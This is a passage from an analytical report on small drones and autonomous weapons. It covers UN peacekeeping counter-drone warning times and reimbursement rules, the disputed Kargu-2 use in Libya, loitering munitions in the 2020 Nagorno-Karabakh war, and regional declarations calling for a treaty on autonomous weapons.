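A drone does not have to be fully autonomous to operate without a radio link. Pre-programmed drones, an old technology, fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. Some piloted drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre and send no radio signal. Other drones have automated final guidance, or lock-on, and can finish the dive after jamming has cut the link. None of these is an autonomous weapon, but they pose much the same problem for a soldier with a jammer.

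Automated final guidance became a mass product in 2025. That July the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian strike drones by the end of the year, under a contract with the Pentagon. In June, Ukraine's military intelligence had described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. This account came from a party to the war that was examining captured equipment, and it does not show how often crews relied on that ability. Still, it suggests that someone had by then at least built and flown a fully autonomous small drone.

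Ukraine has far more jamming than any UN mission faces, and jamming is the main reason to pay for such software. An armed group in Congo or Sudan may have little use for it as long as its ordinary drones get through. But if missions began to install jammers, their attackers would have the same reason to switch. The UN's low estimate may therefore depend partly on its missions being poorly defended at present.

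Class IV might be more useful if it were defined by whether a drone needs a link during its final approach. Missions would then have to plan for many drones that the current scheme puts in Class I.

### How long a camp has to decide

The guidelines put the range of acoustic sensors at about 500 metres and of imaging sensors at about 1,000 metres. If a drone approached at 100 kilometres an hour, a moderate speed for a small strike drone, an acoustic sensor would give about 18 seconds' warning and an imaging sensor about 36.

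The Secretariat's study proposed minimum distances at which equipment should detect a drone and then identify it. A drone flying at the same speed would cover those distances in the following times.

| Equipment | Must detect at | Time left | Must identify at | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | 100 m | 3.6 s | 50 m | 1.8 s |
| Mobile | 500 m | 18 s | 300 m | 10.8 s |
| Fixed | 1,000 m | 36 s | 500 m | 18 s |

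These are minimums, and good equipment should do better. But a handheld system that only just met the standard would identify a drone less than two seconds before impact, too late to help the person holding it.

In the best case in the table, the drone arrives 36 seconds after the first warning. If an operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to find the drone with a camera and confirm what it is, 5 to report it and 5 more to get permission to act, 25 of those seconds are gone. The drone is then about 300 metres away, and 11 seconds remain to stop it. France proposed that the commander of the unit on the spot give permission, which would keep the approval chain short. If the first warning came from an acoustic sensor at 500 metres, the drone would strike 7 seconds before anyone had permission to stop it.

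The figures for human reactions are guesses. A drilled crew on alert could be much faster, while a crew tired by a night of false alarms would be slower. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour, roughly the cruising speed of the larger propeller-driven attack drones, would also cross a camera's 1,000-metre range in only 20 seconds.

Visual confirmation takes the most time in this example, but a mission cannot drop it because it prevents the most serious mistakes. At night or in fog, the rule could leave a crew unable to call a radar track hostile even as it heads straight for the camp.

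Several drones at once are harder to stop. The attackers at Kimoka launched eight from 3.5 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover that distance in about 126 seconds, and a sensor with a range of 1,000 metres would detect it only in the last 36. If the drones arrived together, a crew that needed 25 seconds for each would have time to deal with only one.

### Should a mission's defences fire by themselves?

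This arithmetic is the usual argument for automation, and warships have for decades had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The Secretariat's study calls for equipment that allows both manual and automatic control of countermeasures, including hard-kill ones, and its list of options includes "autonomous turret systems". A contingent that switched such a turret to automatic mode would be using an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, even though it would be shooting at machines. An automatic jammer is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether radio interference counts as applying force.

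Peacekeepers would have good reason to hesitate, because UN helicopters and drones fly from the same camps that the turret would protect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A later American review criticised how much the system's operation relied on automation. The Patriot crews had more training on their system than a contingent on a one-year tour is likely to get.

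Judging by the 36 seconds alone would also overstate the pressure to automate, because a mission can gain time in other ways. A radar that picked up small drones at three kilometres would give 108 seconds at the same speed. Commanders can also give permission in advance, for example by closing the airspace over a base and authorising the duty officer to stop anything unannounced that crosses a set line, though the crew would still have to see the drone first.

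The alarm is the most promising step to automate. A siren can sound whenever a sensor detects a possible drone, without visual confirmation, because a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Eighteen seconds is too short for a chain of command to act but may be long enough for soldiers to reach a bunker twenty metres away. The siren would not protect the fuel store or the vehicles, and soldiers would learn to ignore it after too many false alarms. For a camp with little money, it probably still offers more protection per dollar than a turret.

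Automatic fire is easiest to justify against a group of drones that arrive together, because no human crew could keep up. A mission could allow it only in that situation, give a supervisor a cut-off switch, limit the firing arc to open ground and turn the mode off whenever UN aircraft are near. These limits resemble the ICRC's proposed conditions for autonomous weapons, but a camp with thousands of displaced people outside its fence could not meet the condition that no civilians be present.

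Guterres has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate the rest. A supervised gun that defends a camp against drones would be among the weapons he wants to regulate. But if missions used such guns, soldiers from countries that do not produce autonomous weapons and may want tight limits on them would be using them.

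### Three ways to supply the equipment

A mission can get counter-drone equipment from its contingents, from UN stocks or from a contractor. For a poor troop contributor, these options differ mainly in who pays first.

Contributing countries normally bring their own weapons and vehicles, known as contingent-owned equipment, and the UN reimburses them at a monthly rate. The rate is higher under a "wet lease", where the contributor also maintains the equipment, than under a "dry lease", where the UN does. A manual sets the rates, and a working group of member states revises it every three years. Until 2026 the manual had no entry for counter-drone equipment, so a contributor that brought some had no rate to claim.

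In August 2025 the Secretariat proposed standard rates for nine types of system. Four of them show the range, in US dollars.

| System | Estimated price | Assumed useful life | Monthly wet lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld, soft-kill | 40,000 | 7 years | 656 |
| Handheld, soft and hard-kill | 110,000 | 7 years | 1,805 |
| Mobile, soft and hard-kill | 850,000 | 10 years | 10,838 |
| Fixed, soft and hard-kill | 1,500,000 | 12 years | 16,917 |

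The dry-lease rate is the price divided by the number of months in the useful life, plus a small allowance for accidental loss. For the most expensive system, that is $1,500,000 divided by 144 months ($10,417) plus $250, or $10,667 a month. The wet lease adds $6,250 for maintenance.

A contributor would therefore recover the price only if the system stayed in the mission for its whole useful life. After two years it would have received $256,000, excluding maintenance payments, or about 17 per cent of what it paid. The contributor would still own the system and could use it at home, so the rent would be fair if the equipment stayed useful for the twelve years on which the rent is based. But drone makers change their designs much faster than that, and if the system were obsolete after four years, a fair rent would be about $31,500 a month.

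The working group did not adopt these rates. On 21 January 2026, less than six weeks after the Kadugli attack, it agreed to define counter-drone systems in the manual and to treat payment as a "special case", according to the UN Department of Operational Support's *Counter Unmanned Aerial System (C-UAS) Equipment* (2026). Special-case equipment has no standard rate, so the UN and the contributor agree on a rate for each item. Bangladesh, whose soldiers had died at Kadugli, led the discussion with Indonesia, Australia, France, Sweden, Denmark and the United States.

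France had suggested treating some items as special cases because the equipment varies so much and some of it is confidential. The special-case route also allows a rate that reflects the real price and a realistic lifespan. But it disadvantages governments with few negotiators and little cash. A finance ministry cannot look up the reimbursement before it approves the purchase, and a contributor that badly wants the deployment is poorly placed to hold out for more. Late payment adds to the risk, as contributors in Abyei have found.

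The agreed text also leaves the Secretariat to write the standards that inspectors will use to check the equipment on arrival. It contains none of the minimum ranges from the Secretariat's study. Until the standards exist, a contributor risks buying a system that later fails inspection.

With UN-owned equipment, the UN buys the system, so the troop contributor needs no capital, and the system stays at the base when contingents rotate. But new contingents have to learn a system they never trained on at home, possibly every year. The purchase also comes out of a shrinking mission budget. UN DPO gives a reduced spending ceiling of $263.5 million for the Abyei mission in 2025/26, and the ceiling for the Congo mission fell from $869.1 million to $738.6 million.

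Equipment costs are small by comparison. Ten fixed systems would cost $15 million to buy at the Secretariat's estimated price, or about $2 million a year under the proposed wet lease. That annual cost is less than one per cent of the Abyei mission's reduced ceiling, and the UN could pay it more easily than most troop contributors could pay the $15 million.

Contracting a company is the quickest way to get equipment and people who know how to work it, and the contributor pays nothing. Contracting suits sensors better than weapons because a civilian technician can watch a radar screen, but a mission would want a soldier under its rules of engagement to decide whether to shoot, and handing over to that soldier takes seconds. Companies may also withdraw their staff when a base is under siege and the system matters most.

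For a poor contributor, the best mix is probably UN-owned or contracted sensors and alarms at the main bases and simple hand-carried equipment for patrols, with the UN paying promptly for the patrol equipment. Patrols need their own equipment because fixed systems cannot cover them.

### What missions have received since 2025

According to the Secretary-General's October 2025 report, the UN's technology unit had offered missions three contracted counter-drone capabilities. This does not mean that missions have installed them. The prices above are planning estimates, and there seems to be no public figure for what any mission has paid for an installed system.

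The payment rules have changed further. The working group's key recommendations to the General Assembly's budget committee included counter-drone equipment, according to a United Nations transcript. By June 2026, the UN counted the equipment manual among the guiding documents that had recently changed.

Counter-drone training is behind the guidelines. A year after they came out, the United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements Paper June 2026* (2026), a quarterly list of what missions need from member states, asks for experts to help create training material. It says missions facing drones should have layered defences, meaning several kinds of sensor and countermeasure that back each other up, integrated with the base's operations and defence. It also reports no mission-specific gaps, because contributors had filled every formal request for units. A mission can therefore have every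 unit it requested and still lack protection against drones, if its request didn't include it.

Some of the shortages on the same list are basic. Police units already in the field still need day and night cameras for camp security, and a unit without a night camera cannot visually confirm a drone in the dark. Some police contributors will also need help to bring their equipment up to the required level, and the UN offers to find partner governments for them.

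UN DPO says that the missions in Congo and Lebanon have lost traditional surveillance equipment, which helped warn them of threats, while small drones have multiplied around them. It wants units to assess threats more independently.

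## Loitering munitions in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In 2020 two armed forces suffered heavy defeats against opponents equipped with foreign-made loitering munitions. In Libya, General Khalifa Haftar's forces faced Turkish-made munitions as they retreated from the capital, Tripoli. In Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, Armenian forces faced Israeli-made munitions. Libya became famous as the place where a machine may first have hunted people without supervision, but the evidence is a few sentences in a UN report that leave open whether it happened.

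### The war for Tripoli

In April 2019, Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). The most detailed public account of what followed is the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by a small group of investigators who monitor sanctions on Libya for the Security Council.

At the end of 2019, Haftar's forces had jets, attack helicopters and armed drones, and they controlled the air over most of Libya. The GNA had Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish piloted drones that fire guided missiles. But Haftar's forces easily shot them down with the Pantsir, a Russian-made vehicle carrying guns and missiles, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied.

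Turkey reversed this within months. It signed a military agreement with the GNA in November 2019, then stationed frigates off the coast, put air-defence missiles around the airports and sent advisers. Turkish jammers neutralised Haftar's drones. The GNA's forces went on the offensive on 27 March 2020 and had driven Haftar away from Tripoli by early June. Security Council Report (2021), a research organisation that follows the Council's work, also credits Turkey's support with turning the war.

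### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish defence company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries explosives and dives into its target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) gives its weight as 7 kilograms, its range as 10 kilometres and its flying time as 30 minutes.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya mentioned the weapon in two sentences about the pursuit of Haftar's forces. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It then described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

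Because the Panel wrote "or", piloted TB2s may have done all the damage to any given convoy. The Panel's second sentence describes how the weapons were set up, and a crew may still fly a drone by video link even if it can operate without one. The Panel gave no date, place or death toll for any Kargu-2 strike, and did not specify whether Libyan or Turkish crews launched the drones.

The Panel did report "significant casualties" in the next paragraph. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for students of the laws of war, reprints an article from The Verge that identifies these casualties as Haftar's fighters. The Panel was referring to Pantsir vehicles. Their crews may well have died too, but the Panel did not report their deaths.

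Many accounts date the Kargu-2 attack to March 2020, when the offensive began. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel gave 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2. The drones may have arrived earlier, so a strike could have happened at any time over a period of about ten weeks.

The Panel also gave no separate source for its statement about programming. One footnote covers its whole account of the campaign, listing confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, social media commentary and the Panel's own work. A reader cannot tell whether the claim came from a witness, an officer or marketing material. The Panel had little access to the side that came under attack, since Haftar's liaison officer answered none of its letters. It travelled to Libya only in late November 2020, months after the retreat.

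Even the word "programmed" could mean several things. In a 2018 promotional video, STM described a fire-and-forget attack as one in which the user enters the target's coordinates. A drone used this way would be pre-programmed, and a person would have chosen its target. But coordinates are of little use against a moving convoy, and the Panel's word "find" suggests that the drone searched for something to hit. If it did, it was an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

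### Denials from Ankara

Before 2021, STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. According to Bode and Watts, the company then dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the drone and described every strike as carried out by the operator. In June 2021 its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* describes this as a denial forced by the UN report. Bode and Watts conclude that STM most likely changed only its description of the drone.

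İsmail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, gave a different answer from the manufacturer, STM, which denied that the drone could select its own targets. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as accepting that Turkey could field such a capability, but insisting that its forces never attack a target they have not fully identified. Neither denial settles whether the drones selected their own targets in Libya, because STM was not flying them and Demir was speaking about the Turkish armed forces, when a GNA crew may have launched them.

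Outside analysts also disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, believed the Panel's text heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it sensible to say only that the Kargu-2 could be used that way. He added that howitzers and long-range rockets were firing in the same battle, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties and wondered why the story had attracted so much attention, according to an NPR report carried by WRVO (2021).

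The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, treated autonomous use as established. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons, which goes further than the evidence supports. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* uses the episode more carefully, treating the confusion as a reason for governments to settle their definitions.

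Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate over a first death caused by an autonomous weapon was beside the point. The law allows attacks on retreating soldiers, but not on those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Software might recognise a rifle thrown to the ground, but it would probably not recognise that a man lying still is unconscious. Nasu wrote that using such a weapon while knowing that it cannot make these distinctions may amount to an order to spare nobody, which is a crime. But Nasu doubted that a new treaty would help, and thought commanders could use such weapons lawfully where they had ruled out the presence of civilians.

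Nasu's question matters especially for poorly trained troops. The Panel wrote that Haftar's units had not been trained to defend against these weapons and usually retreated in disarray. Soldiers retreating that way are the most likely to be wounded or trying to surrender.

### How the drones passed an arms embargo

In 2011 the Security Council required all states to stop arms from reaching Libya. The embargo covered the recognised government as well as its enemies. Some states cited a later resolution, which urged them to fight terrorism, as grounds for bringing in forces with the approval of the Government of National Accord (GNA). The UN Panel of Experts on Libya considered that the embargo took precedence.

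The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the arms embargo but did not publish the drones' route into the country. A 7-kilogram quadcopter would have fitted easily into any of the shipments the panel traced. The cargo ship Single Eagle delivered self-propelled anti-aircraft guns in January 2020, and the Bana brought howitzers and armoured vehicles. Crews hid their cargo by stacking containers around the edge of the deck. They also stopped unloading for the 90 minutes each day when commercial satellites could photograph the port. Turkish military transport planes were making deliveries by late May.

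The main task of Irini, the European Union's naval operation off Libya, was to enforce the embargo. On 10 June 2020 its ships tried three times to inspect the freighter Cirkin. Three Turkish frigates blocked the inspections, saying the vessel was under their protection. The next day the Cirkin docked at Misrata, where workers unloaded it in secret while the port was closed to other traffic.

Haftar's suppliers were just as determined. The Panel counted 505 Russian military cargo flights from Syria to Libya in 2020, with room for up to 23,328 tonnes, and dozens of suspicious flights by Emirati military aircraft. Irini, a naval patrol, could not stop these flights, though it seized a tanker of jet fuel bound for Haftar's area in September. The Panel called the embargo "totally ineffective" and explained that shipments are hard to detect or stop when states control the whole supply chain.

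The same table lists a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, among the arms transferred to the GNA's side. The Panel identified it on 6 April 2020 and named no state as responsible for the transfer. The press largely ignored this entry. The Harpy is a much clearer case of an autonomous weapon than the Kargu-2 because it attacks radars without an operator's approval. The Panel did not describe any strike by it.

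Libya's war shows how outside powers can use new weapons in a state whatever its own policy on them. The GNA's interior ministry had asked the central bank for transfers of up to €170 million to a Turkish arms group, and the Panel thought it almost certain that the money was for military goods. But a government that depends on a foreign army to survive is in no position to decide which settings that army's drones may use. Outsiders also gained experience with the weapons while Libyans bore the risk. STM announced an export of the Kargu in July 2021, a few weeks after the controversy, and by 2022 it was advertising the drone as "combat proven", which may refer partly to Turkey's use of it along the Syrian border.

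### What Azerbaijan bought

Armenia won the first war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1994 and still held the region and land around it when Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. When the fighting ended 44 days later, on 10 November, Azerbaijan held much of that land. In September 2023 it took the rest of the region in a day, and nearly all the Armenians living there fled.

Azerbaijan had spent years buying weapons for the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. The Bode and Watts study gives estimates of its loitering munitions from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's arms transfers database.

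| Weapon | Israeli maker | Bought | Estimated stock | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | Israel Aerospace Industries | 2014–2016 | 50 | Radar detector and cameras |
| Orbiter 1K | Aeronautics | 2016–2019 | 80 | Cameras |
| SkyStriker | Elbit Systems | 2016–2019 | 100 | Cameras |

Azerbaijan also built some SkyStrikers at home. Turkey sold it the TB2, the same piloted drone that the GNA had flown. Armenia had a loitering munition of its own design, but it appears to have made little difference.

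Only the Harop could home in on a radar. It is descended from the Harpy, but its maker added cameras and a video link. The manufacturer says an operator uses the video to select the target and can call off the attack. But Asia Times reported that the Harop can home in on radio emissions autonomously, and Bode and Watts think it may be able to, even though its users currently keep a person in control.

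Bode and Watts give the Harop's range as 200 kilometres, while RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* gives 500 to 1,000 kilometres for weapons of this kind. The larger figure may be how far the weapon can fly, and the smaller one how far away its operator can stay in contact with it. A Harop sent beyond its video link would have to find its target without an operator. Nagorno-Karabakh is small enough that Azerbaijani crews would not have needed to send one that far.

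Elbit has marketed the SkyStriker as "fully autonomous", but in the same sentence it refers to targets that the operator designates. Such advertising is poor evidence of whether a weapon selects its own targets, because makers use "autonomous" for everything from navigation to the decision to strike.

### An air defence built for aircraft

To find Armenia's radars, Azerbaijan fitted Soviet-era An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards the front, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions, and Harop loitering munitions could home in on the signal. Azerbaijan announced that a Harop had destroyed part of an S-300, Armenia's most powerful air-defence system, but Armenia denied it. Video posted online appears to show a Harop hitting an S-300's radar.

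Armenia's radar crews could hide from radar-homing weapons by switching off their radars, but then they could not see what was coming. Switching off briefly may be enough against a missile that flies past in seconds. A Harop can circle for up to nine hours, so a crew would have to keep its radar off for much longer.

Radars can also miss small drones that fly slowly. A radar distinguishes an aircraft from the hills behind it by its speed, which shifts the frequency of the returning signal. Designers usually make the radar discard slow returns because most come from the ground, but this may also remove slow drones. The Australian magazine ADBR suggests that this weakness may explain some of the Pantsir's failures in Libya. It also reports that Armenia laid out its defences in zones along a front line, in the Soviet style, because it expected a repeat of the first war.

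The Spanish analyst Marín Delgado (2021), in *Guerra de drones en el Cáucaso Sur*, blames the failure of Armenia's air defences on too few sensors, ageing weapons and poor tactics against drones. Buying newer missiles would have fixed only one of these problems. In Libya, Haftar's newer Pantsirs also failed. Their crews switched to cameras to avoid Turkish jamming and still lost vehicles. Both armies had defences that could threaten crewed jets but coped poorly with many cheaper aircraft arriving alongside jamming and artillery fire. Many small states have air defences no better than Armenia's.

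Ramati, an Israeli specialist in missile defence, writes that Azerbaijan took at least four days to suppress Armenia's mobile air defences and suffered significant losses doing so. Armenian or Russian jamming, and the loss of satellite navigation over the whole battlefield, may have brought down a relatively large number of drones and loitering munitions. Jamming led armies in Ukraine to automate a few years later.

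### Did drones win the war?

About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died. Bode and Watts expect that drones and loitering munitions caused some of these deaths, but nobody has established how many. Azerbaijan counted about 2,900 military dead, which suggests that much of the fighting was on the ground at close range.

Asia Times cites a figure from Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, of 241 Armenian tanks and four S-300s lost. The tank total includes those hit by artillery or abandoned by their crews, so it does not show how many were hit by drones. The website Oryx counted losses from photographs and videos, so its list leaves out any that were not recorded. It also does not identify which loitering munition made a particular strike. Azerbaijan's defence ministry published strike footage every day and showed it on large screens in Baku, but it had a strong incentive to release the hits and withhold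 the misses.

If the estimates of Azerbaijan's stock are right, it had about 230 loitering munitions. Even if each had destroyed a tank, they would not account for all 241 tanks, and crews used many of them on radars, artillery and troops. The reusable TB2s, the artillery and the infantry must have caused much of the destruction. The estimates may omit some munitions made in Azerbaijan, but the stock would have to have been several times larger to change this conclusion.

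European Security & Defence (2021) called the Nagorno-Karabakh war the first modern war decided primarily by unmanned weapons, but also found Azerbaijan's victory unsurprising given the balance of forces and argued that Turkey's stance had deterred Russia from helping Armenia. Azerbaijan also had rocket artillery with a range of 120 to 200 kilometres. Its infantry captured the hilltop town of Shusha just before the ceasefire, reportedly in fog that kept many drones away.

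Azerbaijan also had more troops and weapons in the 1990s, and lost, so superior numbers alone cannot explain its victory in 2020. By then it could see and hit targets far behind the front, and Armenia could not hide them. Drones seem to have made the ground advance possible with losses Azerbaijan would accept. Without them it might still have won, but more slowly and with more dead, and Russia would have had more time to intervene.

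Azerbaijan made few of these weapons but gained a great deal by buying them. According to an analysis in The Moscow Times (2020), this was the war's main lesson for small and middle powers. Remotely operated systems gave them air power, sensors and precision weapons at far lower cost than manned aircraft, and were spreading faster than the means to counter them. Other governments drew the same conclusion, including several in Africa that have since bought armed drones. Limits on these weapons could remove that advantage, so a state in Azerbaijan's position has reason to resist them and one in Armenia's has reason to want them. Armenia later sponsored a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

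### Proving autonomy after an attack

Neither Armenia nor Haftar's forces could prove how the weapons that hit them had chosen their targets. In Libya, the Panel identified the model and reported its programming without showing how it knew about the programming. It did not establish which mode the weapon was in, or confirm any particular strike. Accounts also differ on what hit the Pantsirs in Libya. ADBR credits TB2s with destroying nine, the Panel credits a combination of piloted drones and autonomous weapons, and Bode and Watts write that a Kargu-2 hit one.

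Each kind of evidence can settle some points and leaves others open.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The model, and perhaps the warhead | The mode in use |
| The drone's memory | The software, and perhaps a record of the attack | Often everything, because the explosion destroys it |
| The attacker's video | That a link was working, and what the camera saw | Whether a person or the software picked the target |
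| Radio recordings near the target | Whether the drone was transmitting | Why it was silent: it may have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| Control-station records and crew testimony | The mode and the operator's actions | Little, but the attacker holds them |

Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one used manually. An army that used an autonomous mode unlawfully could therefore claim that an operator had approved the strike, and an army whose operator made a mistake could blame the software. The victim's side would struggle to refute either claim.

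There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which investigators showed that a weapon had chosen its own target among a small state's forces or on its territory. The nearest comparisons come from larger countries. Ukraine based its account of Russia's V2U drone on captured examples, which the Panel in Libya apparently did not have, so Ukraine's account is better evidence of what a weapon can do. In May 2025 India sent Harops against air-defence radars in Pakistan, and Pakistan announced that it had brought down 25 of the Harops. The debris was enough to identify the model, as it might have been in Karabakh, but India did not disclose how its crews had chosen the targets.

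A small state could improve its chances of proving how a drone was operated fairly cheaply. A radio recorder at each air-defence post would show whether a drone was transmitting before it struck, and soldiers could learn to photograph and bag wreckage before moving it. Neither measure would show for certain whether the drone was operating autonomously, but together they would let the state ask the manufacturer specific questions. A refusal to answer would be harder to explain than STM's general denial.

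## Regional declarations by small states, 2023 to 2026

A small state acting alone has little chance of finding out how a drone chose its target or of writing the rules for autonomous weapons. Since 2023, many governments have tried to write those rules by region. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, in the Caribbean Community, and in West Africa have agreed on three separate texts, all supporting a binding instrument on these weapons. Governments in Asia and the Pacific have also met but have agreed on much less. The three texts create no legal duties, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

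### Costa Rica and the Belén Communiqué

Costa Rica's government and a local non-governmental organisation, FUNPADEM, hosted the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. The meeting produced the Belén Communiqué. Thirteen countries from other regions attended as observers, including the United States and Russia, which have both resisted a treaty in the Geneva talks. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, gives the fullest account.

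Published counts of the states behind the communiqué differ. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by the British campaign group Article 36, gives 33, and the ICRC gives 32. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* says 29 states took part in the conference. The region has 33 independent states, so the highest count would mean that all of them joined, at least four without attending. That is possible because a government can endorse a text from its capital, but Docherty and Wareham wrote only of "nearly every country".

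The governments agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, but did not specify which weapons to prohibit. They considered it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" to prevent further dehumanisation of warfare and to keep individuals and states responsible for what happens. They also wanted to discuss the subject in "other multilateral fora" as well as the CCW.

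A week before the conference, the United States had proposed voluntary guidelines on military AI, and the Netherlands had published a call to action that 57 countries endorsed. Neither text included a call for new law. A foreign ministry without a specialist could easily have joined one of them and considered the matter dealt with. The communiqué gave such ministries a regional alternative, and other bodies in the Americas soon followed. In a speech that September, an ICRC official listed texts from that year by the Organization of American States, the Central American Integration System and the Central American Parliament.

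### Crime and policing in the Caribbean declaration

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has fifteen members, fourteen of them independent states. Its crime and security agency, IMPACS, hosted a conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023. The other organisers were the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Stop Killer Robots, and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. CARICOM (2023) reports that member governments attended and adopted a declaration, but does not say how many governments took part.

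The Caribbean governments were more exact than the other two groups about what a treaty should ban. In the passages in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), they would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable [autonomous weapons systems] capable of using force without meaningful human control" and weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate the rest. These are close to the two bans that the ICRC has sought since 2021. Read strictly, though, the ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover a predictable weapon that its user left unsupervised for a week, which would only be regulated.

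Most of the harms that worried these governments could happen in peacetime. *Caribbean Moving Against “Killer Robots”* (Richards, 2023) reports that Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Bahamas were struggling with a rise in murders. Ronald Sanders, an ambassador of Antigua and Barbuda, warned the conference that criminals with autonomous weapons could overwhelm small police forces. The declaration covers the diversion of weapons to armed groups, their effects on law enforcement and border security, and discrimination, for instance by race, class or religion.

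The CCW is badly suited to these concerns because it applies to armed conflict, not to riots or sporadic violence. A gang's drone in Kingston or an automatic gun at a border post would normally fall outside it. In April 2026, Kmentt complained to Asian and Pacific governments that the Geneva talks leave out proliferation, human rights law and international criminal law.

The Caribbean governments also asked donors, companies and universities for money, technical help and training so they could participate properly in the talks. Opinions at the conference differed. Barbados, for example, said autonomous weapons might bring a significant military advantage, although it also raised ethical and practical concerns.

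### The Freetown Communiqué

Sierra Leone hosted a conference of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) on autonomous weapons in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024. President Julius Maada Bio called it the first African regional gathering on the subject (Bio (2024), in *Keynote Address*).

ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) is written on behalf of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" but does not list them. ECOWAS formally had fifteen members at the time, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced in January that they were leaving, and they left a year later. It is therefore unclear whether the communiqué ever represented these three governments, which were among the most exposed to the armed groups it warns about.

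The representatives committed to supporting "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations, but did not say what the prohibitions should be. They also endorsed "working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which implies that West Africa did not yet have one. They described meaningful human control as critical to upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations.

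Their main worry was that autonomous weapons would spread. They expected the weapons to become easy to copy and trade, and to reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups in a region where weak arms controls had already worsened conflicts. They also feared that unequal access to the technology could deepen inequalities and foster prejudice.

The representatives did not mention that outside powers might test new weapons in African wars, although Turkey had brought the Kargu-2 to Libya four years earlier. They also did not mention UN peacekeepers, although Ghana and other ECOWAS members send soldiers to UN missions.

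### Human control without a test

All three groups of governments called for meaningful human control, but none set a test for it. Suppose an operator sends a munition over a road for an hour, tells it to attack only tanks and can switch it off at any time. Whether the operator's control is meaningful depends on how busy the road is, how well the munition recognises tanks, and whether the operator can see enough to know when to intervene. Governments that would disagree about whether this control is meaningful can still sign the same declaration. This makes regional agreement easier but leaves the difficult choices to the treaty's negotiators.

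Costa Rica (2026) used a stricter phrase at the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2026, arguing that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable" human control. For control to be verifiable, someone other than the user must be able to check it. In Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, those under attack could not do so because the attackers held the control-station records. A treaty based on Costa Rica's phrase would probably have to require armed forces to keep such records and show them to others.

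### Asia and the Pacific

The Philippines attended the Belén conference as an observer and held its own meeting ten months later, on 13 and 14 December 2023, in Makati, Metro Manila. Its defence department and the campaign group Nonviolence International Southeast Asia helped to organise the meeting. Twenty-four states from the region attended, along with five observer states and sixteen civil society organisations, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023). A department release from the opening day, *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023), puts attendance at "more than 30 countries".

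Participants recommended further talks, and the hosts planned to publish a report. The department's account mentions no joint declaration. Palau's vice-president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, raised the concern that these technologies might damage the marine environment, which the Freetown text does not mention. At a later event in Geneva, the Philippine Mission passed on the concerns from Manila, and the discussion turned to how to reach states outside the CCW.

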